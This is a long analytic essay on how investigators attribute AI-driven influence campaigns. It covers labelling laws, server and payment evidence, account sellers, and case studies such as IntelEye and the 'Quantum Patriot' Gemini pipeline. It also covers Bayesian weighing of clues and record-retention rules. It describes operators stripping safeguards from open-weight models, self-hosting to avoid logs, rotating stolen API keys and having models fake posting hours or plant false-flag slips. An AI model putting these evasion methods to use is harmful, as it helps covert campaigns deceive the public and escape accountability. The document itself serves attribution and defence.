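Article 50 also requires companies that provide interactive AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gives the example of an AI agent's email with a label at the top. The 600 accounts would defeat the purpose of this rule, but an agent can disclose that it is AI without revealing who runs it.

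The Act requires labels on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. To rely on that exception, the marketing firm would have to identify the responsible person or company. This could help investigators find out who approved the comments, but only after they had found the firm.

California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature postponed from January to August 2026, applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and does not cover text. A time and a unique identifier embedded in a fake photograph could help the provider find the customer who made it. The act bars public detection tools from revealing personal provenance data, so an outside investigator would still need the provider's records.

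India's rules also require large social media platforms to ask users whether an upload is synthetic and to check their answers. A false declaration might help prove deception once investigators have identified the user. The required metadata identifies the service used to make the content, but not the customer who used it.

China's measures come closest to making content traceable to a person. If the provider stores each item's number with the customer account, the number in a file's metadata could lead directly to that account. Users can ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then keep logs that include information about the recipient for at least six months. Foreign investigators would probably need help from Chinese authorities to get those logs. They would be unlikely to get that help in a case like the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, in which OpenAI linked the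 user to Chinese law enforcement.

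## Evidence from infrastructure, payments, suppliers and leaks

An operator can avoid leaving several kinds of evidence by downloading a model and running it on its own machines. No model provider then holds the prompts or any logs to search for canaries, and the operator can turn off any watermark. But the operator still needs computers, social media accounts and money, and usually has to deal with other people to get them.

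On 18 September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Iranian, Chinese and Israeli groups had used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to run influence campaigns. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), the operators altered the models to get around safeguards and used them to build hundreds of agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, wrote posts and coordinated their messages. US officials considered this one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the campaigns were relatively crude.

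US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups, and the Israeli campaigns to two private firms. Little is public about how they did so.

The Iranian campaign is the easiest to compare with other evidence, because it closely resembles a network that Meta had disclosed three weeks earlier. In both descriptions, accounts posing as Americans in major cities posted memes critical of the Republican Party, tagged journalists and politicians, and gained nearly 80,000 followers. However, Meta lists only 35 accounts and mentions some AI-generated content but no agents. Axios did not consider the tactics especially novel.

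If this was the same network, US officials may have had evidence of AI agents that Meta lacked or did not publish. They may also have used the word "agent" more loosely. Two or three people could run 35 accounts by hand, so the network's size does not show whether it used agents.

### IntelEye's 10,000 accounts

One of the two Israeli firms, IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders had worked at the spyware maker NSO Group, has confirmed much of what its agents did. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the *New York Times* that the company bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave them to autonomous agents. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents, which the company built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, commented on posts to boost engagement, but Sellek said they were not very successful.

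The newspaper and Sellek disagree about what the accounts were for. The newspaper reported that IntelEye used them to manipulate political debate before Israel's election, posting both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Sellek replied that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns" and that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

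The agents posted on both sides, which fits a test, since a client would normally want to help one side. It also fits a demonstration for potential customers, or an attempt to build an audience before choosing a side. Even if this was research, the agents were commenting in a real election debate. Documents from before the newspaper's inquiries would be better evidence than either side's description. A dated test plan or a warning to the platforms would support IntelEye's account, while a client's brief or an invoice for election work would contradict it.

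Public records describe the company but not this project. The Israel Innovation Authority's directory entry, *INTELEYE LTD*, lists seven employees, Sellek as chief executive, and governments and businesses as target customers. A company that sells detection tools to governments might have the same entry as one that sells influence campaigns.

Ownership is also hard to establish from public statements. The Intercept (2024) reported that another co-founder had described Shalev Hulio, who left NSO in 2022, as an investor in IntelEye. Sellek said Hulio held no shares. Both statements could be true, because people can invest without yet owning shares, for example through a loan that later converts into shares.

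### What an operator gives up by self-hosting

Operators lose little by switching from hosted models to open-weight ones they run themselves. Short political comments rarely need the best model available, and Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The difference was 8 points on its capability index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

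A campaign of this size also doesn't need much hardware. Suppose the 600 accounts in the invented campaign post 30,000 comments a day, and the model reads 3,000 tokens of instructions and conversation before writing each one. That is 90 million tokens a day. A server that reads 5,000 tokens a second would take five hours to read them, plus the time to write the comments.

If the marketing firm rents that server, the cloud company will have payment and connection details and, in some countries, may have checked the firm's identity, but it will not normally have the prompts. If the firm buys a machine and keeps it in the office, the only record may be a receipt from the shop. To find such a firm, investigators have to start with something it exposed to the internet or bought from someone else.

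### Domains, servers and certificates

Campaigns often send readers to websites, which leave more public records than social media accounts do. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and a Ukrainian government centre, explains how analysts use one suspicious site to look for others. They look up its registration, the addresses of the servers that have hosted it and the certificates that secure its connections, then search for other sites with the same details.

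| Record | What it can connect | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Sites with the same registrant, or registered minutes apart | Large registrars have many customers, and privacy services hide their names |
| Server address | Sites that run on the same machine | Cheap hosting companies put thousands of unrelated sites on one machine |
| Security certificate | Several site names on one certificate | Some network companies put unrelated customers on a shared certificate |
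| Advertising identifier | Sites whose advertising income goes to one account | Someone may have copied a page's code, identifier included |
| Redirect domain | Advertisements that pass readers through the same site | Some redirect services have many customers |

A domain's registration record occasionally includes its owner's name. Smith and colleagues looked up fondfbr.ru and found that it belonged to the Foundation for Combating Repression, a Russian organisation with reported links to Yevgeny Prigozhin's network. A covert operator would more often use a privacy service or someone else's details.

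Smith and colleagues warn that any one of these matches may be a coincidence, and that analysts should look for several that support the same conclusion. Two sites on the same cheap server could easily be unrelated. If they also share an advertising account and a certificate, it is much more likely that the same operator controls both. Operators often separate their sites only after the campaign has begun, so historical records may still show that the sites once shared a server.

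These records mostly connect one site to another. Investigators usually need the hosting company's customer file or a payment record to connect a group of sites to a person.

### Following the money

Smith and colleagues consider financial records some of the clearest evidence of who controls an operation, because money is harder to disguise than content or behaviour. An operator can easily invent 600 voters, but a payment has to move between two real accounts. These records are also the hardest to obtain, since banks, payment companies and advertising platforms generally release them only to the police or under a court order.

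Cryptocurrency is a partial exception because many blockchains are public. Suppose the client pays the marketing firm in bitcoin. Investigators could trace the payment like this:

1. They learn from a seller of fake accounts that the buyer paid from address A.
2. They search the public ledger and find a payment to a hosting company that drew on address A and address B together. The payer normally needs the private keys to both, so one person or firm probably controls both addresses.
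3. They see that address B had earlier received a large payment from address C.
4. They find that the money in address C came from an exchange, a company that swaps ordinary currency for cryptocurrency.
5. They ask the exchange which customer made that withdrawal.

Anyone can carry out the middle three steps, but the first and last require private records, and only the last produces a name. The second step is an inference that can fail, because some services combine many people's coins in one transaction, in which case address B could belong to a stranger. The exchange's customer may also be a front company, or a person who lent their identity for a fee.

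A payment shows that a client and a marketing firm have a relationship, but it doesn't show what the money was for. If the firm also designs the client's brochures, a transfer of $50,000 does not prove that the client paid for fake accounts. Investigators would need a contract, an invoice or a message connecting the money to the campaign. Government procurement records sometimes contain such a contract, although a ministry is unlikely to publish one that describes the work honestly.

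The ranking of financial evidence seems right for identifying sponsors, because a sponsor may leave no other trace. But it is based on reasoning and experience rather than a count of cases. The technical part of Smith and colleagues' own case studies has sections on infrastructure and platforms but none on finance, which fits their observation that investigators working from open sources rarely have financial evidence.

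### Account sellers

IntelEye got about one working account for every ten it bought. At that rate, the marketing firm would have to buy 6,000 accounts to keep 600 running. The seller might have records of the order and payment, and a list of every account delivered. The list would be unusually good evidence because it would link accounts that had never posted the same text, shared a device or supported the same candidate. It would also include the 5,400 accounts that failed, some of which might still have unmasked login details.

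Outsiders seldom see a seller's records, but they can look for accounts that someone seems to have kept in reserve. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) describes a network of X accounts that were all created in 2023 and almost all silent until January 2025. The researchers also collected the partly visible email addresses behind the accounts. A few letters and a domain can't identify anyone, but the same unusual pattern across dozens of accounts suggests that someone registered them as a batch.

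A seller may have created a batch of accounts, so accounts from the same batch do not necessarily belong to the same client. One account farm can supply a political campaign, a cryptocurrency fraud and a shop that wants better reviews. Sellers of phone numbers for receiving confirmation codes can also have unrelated customers. Investigators therefore need to know who bought a particular account or number, as well as who supplied it.

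### Doppelganger and the Social Design Agency

Doppelganger shows that investigators can get much closer to the people directing a campaign with documents than with infrastructure. The campaign relied on a constantly changing set of websites, many of which imitated real news sites. Meta attributed it to the Social Design Agency in 2022.

In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's domains. Its affidavit alleged that Russia's Presidential Administration had directed the agency, the company Structura and the organisation ANO Dialog. The affidavit quoted internal documents, including notes of meetings with officials. The same month, European news organisations reported on a large leak of the agency's files, which included campaign plans and progress reports.

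Domain records alone could not have supported that allegation. They can show that one group controlled many sites, but an official who only approved the plan in a meeting would not appear in them. Meeting notes can show who asked for what.

Seizure affidavits and leaked files both need checking. A judge can approve a seizure on probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, so the affidavit shows what investigators alleged and some of their reasons. Whoever leaks files can leave some out or add forgeries. The best test of a leaked file is whether it contains something outsiders could not have known when it was written, such as the wording of an article that appeared a week later.

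The campaign continued after the exposure. Meta reports that Doppelganger's daily activity stopped in late January 2026, then resumed in March with advertisements aimed at Hungary before its election. The people behind it also started smaller campaigns. In one, the agency's operators promoted supposedly local news sites through advertisements that sent readers through an intermediate domain, newspace.today. The operators also used geofencing, which shows a page only to visitors in chosen countries, so a reviewer elsewhere may see something harmless.

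Redirects and geofencing helped Meta connect the new sites to old ones, because it had reported the same combination in 2023 and 2024. By 2026, though, anyone could have read those reports and copied the methods. Doppelganger's use of the same contractor as ANO Dialog is harder for an imitator to fake.

Meta traced another 2026 campaign to ANO Dialog and a Russian public relations firm. The operators promoted Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, to Americans while surveying Americans on whether they liked him. Operators who measure public opinion during a campaign probably have to show results to someone. The survey data would be worth looking for in any seized or leaked files, because a report containing it may be addressed to the client.

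### The "Quantum Patriot" pipeline

Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes how, in May 2026, security researchers found the infrastructure of a single operator who worked with AI. The operator had accidentally left everything in the working environment exposed, which revealed almost as much as a leak from an agency might have. The operator, a Russian speaker, had run a Telegram channel for five years in the persona of a patriotic American veteran. The channel had about 17,000 subscribers and was aimed at supporters of Donald Trump and believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory.

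The operator called the content system "Quantum Patriot". Its scripts sent news stories to Google's Gemini model, which looked for a "hidden angle" and rewrote each story in the veteran's voice. The operator could approve each post or let the system publish by itself.

The operator used Google's Gemini rather than a self-hosted model, with 73 access keys that were probably stolen, and had Gemini write a program to rotate through them. Google's account records would therefore have pointed first to the keys' owners, with the campaign's requests scattered across their accounts. The whole operation could be seen in one place in the exposed files.

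The files also preserved clues that the operator had removed from public view. One night, while the operator was probably asleep for nine hours, the system posted every 20 minutes, and Russian slang appeared in the English text. The operator complained about this to Gemini in Russian. Gemini then changed the schedule so that nothing appeared between 3 and 6 a.m. US Eastern time and most posts came out in the middle of the day. After that, the channel's posting times would have looked like an American's, but the complaint remained in the files.

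The files also contained evidence of motive. Trend Micro concluded that the campaign was more likely fraud than politics, even though a Russian speaker who poses as an American patriot looks like part of a state campaign. The operator called the subscribers "mammoths", Russian slang for people who are easy to cheat. The operator also asked how much a "pump and dump" (talking up a cryptocurrency and then selling it) would earn once 5,000 people were active. Trend Micro searched the channel for words such as "Russia", "Putin" and "Ukraine" and found them in 6.4% of messages, none of which advocated Russian interests.

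That conclusion is well supported for the channel, although the evidence doesn't rule out a sponsor who communicated with the operator elsewhere. The published evidence identifies the operator only by the Telegram handle "bandcampro", not by legal name. Police could next seek records from Telegram, Google's cloud service and the network company Cloudflare, all of which the operator used, and look for CREDENTIALS.md, a file in which the operator asked Gemini to collect access details.

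Financial evidence was less helpful than Smith and colleagues' ranking might suggest, because there was little income or spending to follow. Stolen keys kept the operator's costs near zero, and blockchain records showed that the cryptocurrency scheme had earned no meaningful returns.

### When one person replaces a team

Larger teams are more likely to leak. Suppose each person who knows about a campaign independently has a 2% chance per year of leaking something that identifies it. With 300 people, the number of operators that a Chinese user's documents claimed for one province, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%. With seven people, the size of IntelEye in the Israeli directory, the chance is 13%, and with one person it is 2%.

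The 2% is invented, but any similar figure gives the same pattern. Agents can replace the operator's staff but not the people on the client's side who know about the campaign. If there are five such people, a lone operator brings the total to six and the chance of a leak to 11%.

| Evidence | Large team | One person with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Former staff | Many possible witnesses | None, apart from people at the client or suppliers |
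| Work reports and staff messages | Managers need them | Necessary only if a client wants reports |
| Instructions | People can give them aloud | Agents usually need them in writing |
| Passwords, scripts and plans | Spread among several people | Often together on one machine |
| Domains, servers and bought accounts | Present | Present, though one person may need fewer suppliers |
| Payments | Wages, contractors and the client's fee | Mainly the client's fee |

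Investigators gain most from the written instructions. A manager can tell an employee in private to attack a journalist and leave no record, but an agent needs the order as text or as speech that software turns into text. The operator of "Quantum Patriot" left orders, complaints and plans for the money in writing, although no colleague needed to read them.

But investigators have to get access to the files first. Although careless configuration exposed this operator, a more careful one could encrypt the machine, delete old sessions and keep the server off the public internet. The full evidence may then exist in only one place, whereas members of a large team hold copies that they may leak after a quarrel or resignation, or forward to the wrong address.

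Even with AI agents, a sponsor has to pay someone to run a campaign, unless the sponsor runs the agents personally. A wealthy activist with a self-hosted model, one computer and a few hundred bought accounts would have no employees, contractor or client. The account seller might be the only other person with a record of the campaign, and might know the buyer only by a cryptocurrency address.

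## Combining evidence and stating confidence

Investigators rarely find a single record that links a post to a sponsor. More often they have a shared server, a payment and some posts that suit a client's interests, and have to decide what conclusion these support together.

Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, proposed a framework for doing this in a joint report for two centres, one specialising in strategic communications for NATO and the other in hybrid threats (Hybrid CoE). They distinguish technical evidence, such as server addresses and payments, from behavioural evidence about how accounts act and contextual evidence about what a campaign says and who might benefit. Each can come from open sources, from a company's proprietary records or from classified intelligence. For the invented campaign, the evidence might look like this:

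| | Open sources | Proprietary sources | Classified sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | The campaign's website shares a server with the marketing firm's | Facebook's login records and the model provider's account records | Intercepted traffic from the firm's network |
| Behavioural | The accounts comment on the same pages within minutes | The accounts' activity in private groups | Intercepted orders to the firm's staff |
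| Contextual | The comments suit the client's interests | Similarities to campaigns that Facebook removed earlier | An informant's account of what the client wanted |

Investigators also assess the legal and ethical risks before they name anyone. They might be sued for libel, expose a secret source or publish the personal data of real voters who argued with the accounts.

The framework has spread since 2022. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) kept the three categories but dropped classified sources. *A Framework for Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, Isaksson and Pamment, 2025) updated the framework for ADAC.io, an EU research project. In a November 2025 talk, *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*, Palmertz said the framework had also influenced the threat intelligence company Recorded Future and the EU's system for exposing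 foreign interference. In January 2026, Smith and colleagues published a test of the framework on Russian operations aimed at Ukraine and its neighbours.

### Precision and confidence

An attribution can be correct but vague. Smith and colleagues distinguish four levels of precision:

| Who the attribution identifies | Example |
|---|---|
| Actors in a country | OpenAI's conclusion that the Burke Institute's promoters were very likely in Russia |
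| People associated with an organisation | Anthropic's finding that employees of the MEK's political front took part in a campaign |
| An organisation acting for a state | The US allegation that Russia's Presidential Administration directed the Social Design Agency |
| Named individuals, their organisation and the state behind them | Britain's naming of two Russian military intelligence officers over the 2018 Skripal poisoning |

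These levels are for state-sponsored campaigns. For a commercial campaign, the third level would be a firm acting for a named client.

A precise claim can never be more probable than a vaguer claim it implies. If a marketing firm is in France, "this firm ran the accounts" cannot be more likely than "someone in France ran the accounts". Investigators should therefore give a separate confidence level for each part of a claim. Anthropic did something like this when it described a surveillance operation against Uyghurs in Syria as aligned with the Chinese government, but had only low confidence that the user was a contractor for state security rather than part of the security service.

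Readers interpret words such as "likely" differently, so some organisations attach numbers to them. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means 25–35% and "highly likely" means 80–90%. Microsoft instead uses "confidence" to describe the quality of the evidence. High confidence requires high-quality information or an issue that allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence, and low confidence means the information is questionable or fragmentary.

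The probability that a conclusion is true is different from the quality of the evidence behind it. An investigator with complete records might be very confident that two employees shared a login, but still see only a 50% chance that a particular one of them wrote an order. A good attribution states both.

Smith and colleagues recommend defining every term, but they use confidence labels inconsistently in their own report. In their comparison of scales, they define 80–100% as "very high" confidence under the ADAC.io framework, but they rate their main finding "High (≥80%)".

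### Degrees of state responsibility

Knowing that a campaign helps a government does not show what the government did. Smith and colleagues adapt a spectrum that Jason Healey, a cyber policy researcher, devised for cyberattacks. It has ten categories. In two of them the state tries to stop the activity, with or without adequate laws and skills. The other eight describe increasing involvement, apart from the case of rogue officials:

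| Category | What the state does | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Knows about the campaign but does not act | Signs that officials knew |
| Encouraged | Encourages outsiders who run the campaign | Officials repeat the campaign's claims |
| Shaped | Gives outsiders some informal support | Contacts with officials; claims that change as the official line changes |
| Coordinated | Coordinates outsiders and helps them, often secretly | Contracts, shared information or technical help |
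| Ordered | Has outsiders run the campaign on its behalf | Direct commands, usually with substantial resources |
| Rogue-conducted | Nothing officially, but some officials run the campaign without approval | Official involvement and proof that the government had not approved it |
| Executed or integrated (two categories) | Controls the campaign directly | Government staff and resources |

Healey uses a spectrum because policymakers often need to know which state to blame more than who was at the keyboard. This makes sense for diplomacy, but GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) explains that only legal attribution, not political blame, can establish that a state has committed an internationally wrongful act. Australia attributes an activity to a state if a state body carried it out, or if the people responsible were exercising governmental authority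 or acting under the state's direction or control, according to a collection of national positions published by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia. A government that only encouraged the 600 accounts would probably not meet this test.

### The finding on the corruption campaign

The most detailed case in Smith and colleagues' test concerns claims that Ukraine is hopelessly corrupt. Analysts collected more than 130,000 messages about corruption from July to December 2023 and identified 86 "incidents", each with at least six messages on a shared theme. They classed 462 of the sources as directly affiliated with Russia and 223 as bots.

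The technical evidence included groups of Telegram channels that reposted the same material within one to three minutes. Many of the posts came from a single channel, and some of the channels that forwarded them imitated local Ukrainian media. The behavioural evidence included 19 nearly identical comments that 11 accounts posted on Ukrainian news pages. The comments matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia. The contextual evidence was that the claims resembled Russian state propaganda and became more frequent after President Zelenskyy's visit to the United States in December.

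Smith and colleagues rated the technical evidence moderate to high and the other two categories high. They concluded with high confidence that the campaign was between "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated" by Russia. They acknowledged that they had no payment records or contracts and that some of the people spreading the claims may not have known about the campaign.

The evidence of coordination is good, especially the comment templates. But anyone who reads a public channel can paste its templates, so comments that match them do not show that a government assigned the work. The claim that the comments were "state-coordinated" is therefore less well supported than the claim that pro-Russian groups organised them.

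The contextual evidence also has a selection problem. Analysts chose the incidents partly because their claims matched Kremlin propaganda, then counted that match as evidence of Russian involvement. Incidents chosen this way would match the propaganda no matter who created them. The timing and the use of state media avoid some of this problem, but a fairer test would be to group the messages without looking at their politics, then check whether the groups tied to Russia by other evidence were more likely to match Kremlin propaganda.

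### Combining clues with odds

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each clue should change their minds about a suspect. They start with the odds that the suspect is responsible before considering the clues, then multiply those odds by each clue's likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the clue would be if the suspect were responsible than if the suspect were not.

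Suppose ten marketing firms could have run the 600 accounts, and nothing yet distinguishes them. The odds for any one firm are 1 to 9, or 10%. Investigators then learn three things about one of the firms:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The firm and the campaign share a hosting server | 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| The firm paid the company that supplied the accounts | 20 | 120 to 9 | 93% |
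| The comments match the firm's political work | 2 | 240 to 9 | 96% |

The calculation assumes that the clues are independent. Suppose, however, that the company that supplied the accounts is a reseller that also rents out the server. Any customer who paid the reseller would probably end up on that server, whether or not they directed the campaign. The shared server then adds almost no evidence beyond the payment, so the two clues together should still multiply the odds by only 20. The odds become 1 × 20 × 2 to 9, or 40 to 9, and the probability falls to 82%.

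The chance that investigators have the wrong firm has risen from about 4% to 18%, although they have not lost any evidence. Both results would count as "very high" confidence on the scale in Smith and colleagues' report, which is a good reason to give the number as well.

The payment's ratio may also be too high, since the firm might only have been renting a server for its own website. If the payment and the server together have a ratio of 6, the probability is 57%. The probability also depends on the starting odds. With 100 possible firms instead of ten, the original three clues would give 71%, and the version with one reseller would give 29%.

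Analysts probably become overconfident most easily when their evidence is correlated, because several clues from one source look like corroboration. Sorting evidence into categories does not prevent this. In the corruption case, Smith and colleagues' final assessment lists "simultaneous posting" as technical evidence and "coordinated posting" as behavioural evidence. These could be largely the same observation, and one person with scheduling software could produce both. Similarly, a single instruction from a client could make accounts post together and repeat the same claim.

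Published reports that agree can rely on the same evidence. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations and found that 26 cited someone else's attribution, another ten added evidence to one, and only 19 made their own. Platforms have told selected research teams about upcoming takedowns and suggested public examples for them to examine. If three of those teams agree with Meta, their reports may all depend on the same unpublished login records. An investigator should trace each report back to its original evidence before counting it as independent evidence.

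Investigators can also make the opposite mistake. Palmertz warns against drawing strong conclusions from weak signals, but also against "linkage blindness", the failure to connect related incidents over time. An investigator who treats every campaign as a new case might never notice that the same small reseller appears in five of them.

### What agents do to the clues

Anthropic has warned that the sophistication of a hacking operation no longer indicates who is behind it, and this applies at least as well to influence campaigns. Smith and colleagues suggest that signs of substantial resources, such as paid staff who create and distribute content, can support a finding of state coordination. But hundreds of convincing personas in several languages no longer imply a large paid staff.

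Behavioural clues are also easier to change. The operator of "Quantum Patriot" used AI to make a Russian-run channel keep an American's working hours. In the MEK case, the operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy the activist's style. They then used Claude to hold political conversations with the activist's contacts. Style can still help identify an author, but it is poor evidence when someone has given a model thousands of examples to imitate.

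Contextual clues have weakened too. In the operation in Syria, a Chinese-speaking user who knew no Arabic used Claude to approach targets in the regional dialect and check the messages for mistakes. Messages in fluent Arabic would once have suggested that the team included an Arabic speaker.

A campaign's content can point to the wrong country by accident. The fake news site "Malaysia Pulse", part of the platform that Anthropic linked to the Turkish company BBS, republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without crediting them. An analyst who recognised the articles but had no other evidence might have suspected Russia or China.

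A false flag deliberately points investigators to the wrong culprit. Microsoft describes campaigns and personas that one country designs to look as if they have another country's background and motives. Pamment and Smith warn that asking who benefits can mislead investigators for the same reason. Planting false clues used to require someone who knew the other country's language and habits. With an agent, the operator may only need to add a line to the instructions, such as "make an occasional mistake typical of a Russian speaker".

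A clue can quickly become useless when operators plant it or remove it, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose Russian slips appear in 30% of campaigns by Russian speakers and, by accident, in 3% of other campaigns. A slip then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If a tenth of the other operators start planting slips, the share of their campaigns with slips rises from 3% to 12.7%, and the ratio falls to 2.4. If Russian speakers also use a model to remove most of their own slips, leaving them in only 10% of their campaigns, the ratio drops to 0.8, which makes a Russian slip slight evidence against a Russian-speaking operator.

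None of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report is a clear case of agents framing another country. Such framing is still plausible because it is so easy to do, and investigators should give less weight to easily planted clues before false flags become common.

Other evidence is harder to fake:

- **Money.** To frame the marketing firm with a bank record, a rival would have to make a payment from the firm's own account or open a convincing account in its name. A writing style costs almost nothing to copy.
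- **Access.** Anthropic matched text that Claude had produced for a user, word for word, to a post on Sputnik Africa's X account. Anyone can imitate the Russian state outlet, but an outsider would have to break into the account to publish there.
- **Repeated tasking.** A rival could forge one instruction file. It would be much harder to forge months of dated requests in a provider's log, especially if the campaign repeatedly changed course just after the client's private meetings.

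This is a good reply to the claim that agents make attribution hopeless, but outside researchers can seldom get these records, so they depend more on style, timing and content, which agents can fake. Front companies and stolen accounts can still mislead investigators who have the records.

### How much proof is enough

The proof an investigator needs depends on what someone intends to do with the finding.

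| Decision | What has to be shown | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Platform takedown | The accounts broke the platform's rules | The platform's own judgement |
| Public accusation | A named country, firm or person was responsible | No general standard, though libel law may apply |
| Sanctions | The person or organisation meets the legal criteria | In the EU, a sufficiently solid factual basis if the target goes to court |
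| Criminal conviction | A particular defendant committed a crime | Proof beyond reasonable doubt in many countries |

Facebook could remove the 600 accounts without knowing who ran them. In an example from Pamment and Smith, a platform finds that one user has systematically set up dozens of accounts and removes them under its terms of service. It doesn't need to know the user's politics or identify a sponsor to do this. A takedown is therefore weak evidence that the platform could prove a government's involvement.

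Publicly accusing someone is riskier. If investigators named the firm every time they were 82% confident, they would be wrong almost one time in five. They could instead publish the claim they can support best, for example that the accounts belonged to one network, and leave out the firm's name until they know what the payment was for.

Governments also consider matters unrelated to the evidence. EU Cyber Direct's *Charting of National Attribution Policies* treats the decision to accuse, wait or decline as a political one for each state. In 2020 the EU's diplomatic service reportedly softened a report on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing, even though the report only summarised existing research. A government may stay silent because it lacks proof, or because it wants to protect an informant or a trade negotiation.

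Sanctions can freeze a firm's money without a criminal trial, so they require less proof than a conviction. The authorities may still have to defend their decision to sanction the firm in court, where agreement among platforms that Russia was involved would be weak evidence against that particular firm.

States face a stricter test if they take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break international law but are allowed in response to another state's wrongdoing. Davis explains in *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution* that the law does not excuse a mistake about which state was responsible. A state that acts on an 82% probability and targets the wrong country has itself broken the law.

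A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which courts do not define as a percentage. Even near-certainty about the firm would not be enough, because prosecutors would have to prove what "dk" or the client personally did and intended. They would also need a crime to charge. Smith and colleagues describe foreign information manipulation as mostly not illegal, so prosecutors might have a better case over the stolen access keys or the false claim that a journalist took bribes than over the campaign as a whole.

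## Laws on keeping records and handing them over

A prosecutor can use the message in which "dk" ordered an attack, or the bank transfer that names the client, only if somebody kept it and the prosecutor can get it in time. Model providers delete most prompts within weeks, but a prosecutor may wait most of a year for evidence from another country.

### How long companies keep records

For customers who connect their own software to a model, OpenAI's *Your data* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* both give 30 days as the normal limit for keeping prompts and responses. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for the Gemini API. The rules of all three providers and of the platforms have important exceptions.

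| Service | Normal period | When records last longer | When records are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's programming interface | Up to 30 days | Some data from agents that OpenAI hosts stays until the customer deletes it | Approved customers can have zero retention |
| Anthropic's programming interface | Up to 30 days | Up to two years if safety software flags the content | Some customers have zero-retention agreements |
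| Gemini's programming interface | 55 days | No longer period stated | No exemption stated |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts only, up to 90 days | No longer period stated | Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default |
| X | Profile and posts for the life of the account | 90-day snapshot if police ask | Connection logs may last only "a very brief period" |
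| Facebook and Instagram | No fixed period in Meta's police guidelines | 90-day freeze if police ask | Content the user deleted before police asked |

Under a 30-day limit, the provider holds only the most recent 30 days of prompts. Suppose the 600 accounts comment for three months before an election, and police ask the provider to preserve the data 20 days after the vote. Only prompts from the last ten days of the campaign remain. Companies usually keep billing records longer because they need them for accounting, so police may still learn who paid for the model after the prompts are gone.

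Under a zero-retention agreement the provider normally stores no prompts, so a canary search would have to run as the messages arrived. OpenAI's customers need its approval for such an agreement, which an anonymous operator might struggle to get but a marketing firm with ordinary clients might not. Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as standard on its most capable models in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The change does little about political comments, because older models can write them well and eligible customers can still use those models without retention.

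Anthropic's *Covered Models* also describes a new option that lets organisations keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. This makes sense for a hospital or a bank, but if a front company qualified, the people with the most reason to delete the record of its prompts would control that record.

Platforms keep public material longest, although it is the least useful for finding a person. X keeps profiles and posts for as long as the account exists, according to a copy of its privacy policy recorded in May by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. But X's *Guidelines for law enforcement* says that connection logs may disappear very quickly, and that X does not require a real name or verify identity.

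### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs for at least six months. Annex III classes AI systems intended to influence an election or how people vote as high-risk, but excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that schedules canvassers. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

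The Act's "provider" is whoever develops the system and puts it into use under its own name. For the 600 accounts, the marketing firm would be both the provider and the deployer. The company that supplied the underlying model sells it for general use and did not intend it to influence elections, so the six-month duty would not normally apply to its records.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The National Law Review gives the new start date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027, so the duties will not yet apply to those systems during France's presidential election in spring 2027.

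Even then, the duty would do little to make a covert firm keep an honest log. It could matter more for a supplier like BBS if that supplier had customers and assets in the EU, because a fine could then hurt it. But Article 12 requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, and those logs need not show who gave each order.

### Demanding records in the United States

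Most of the platforms and model providers in the published cases are American. The main US law on their stored records is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which requires more justification for access to more revealing data. Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities* describes three levels of justification.

| What police need | What Meta may have to hand over | Possible use against the 600 accounts |
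|---|---|---|
| A subpoena in a criminal investigation | Name, email address, card details and recent login addresses | Finding a card or address that several accounts share |
| A court order | Message headers and other connection records, but no content | Seeing whom the accounts were in contact with |
| A search warrant, based on probable cause | Messages, photographs, posts and location | Reading orders sent by private message, unless end-to-end encryption protects them |

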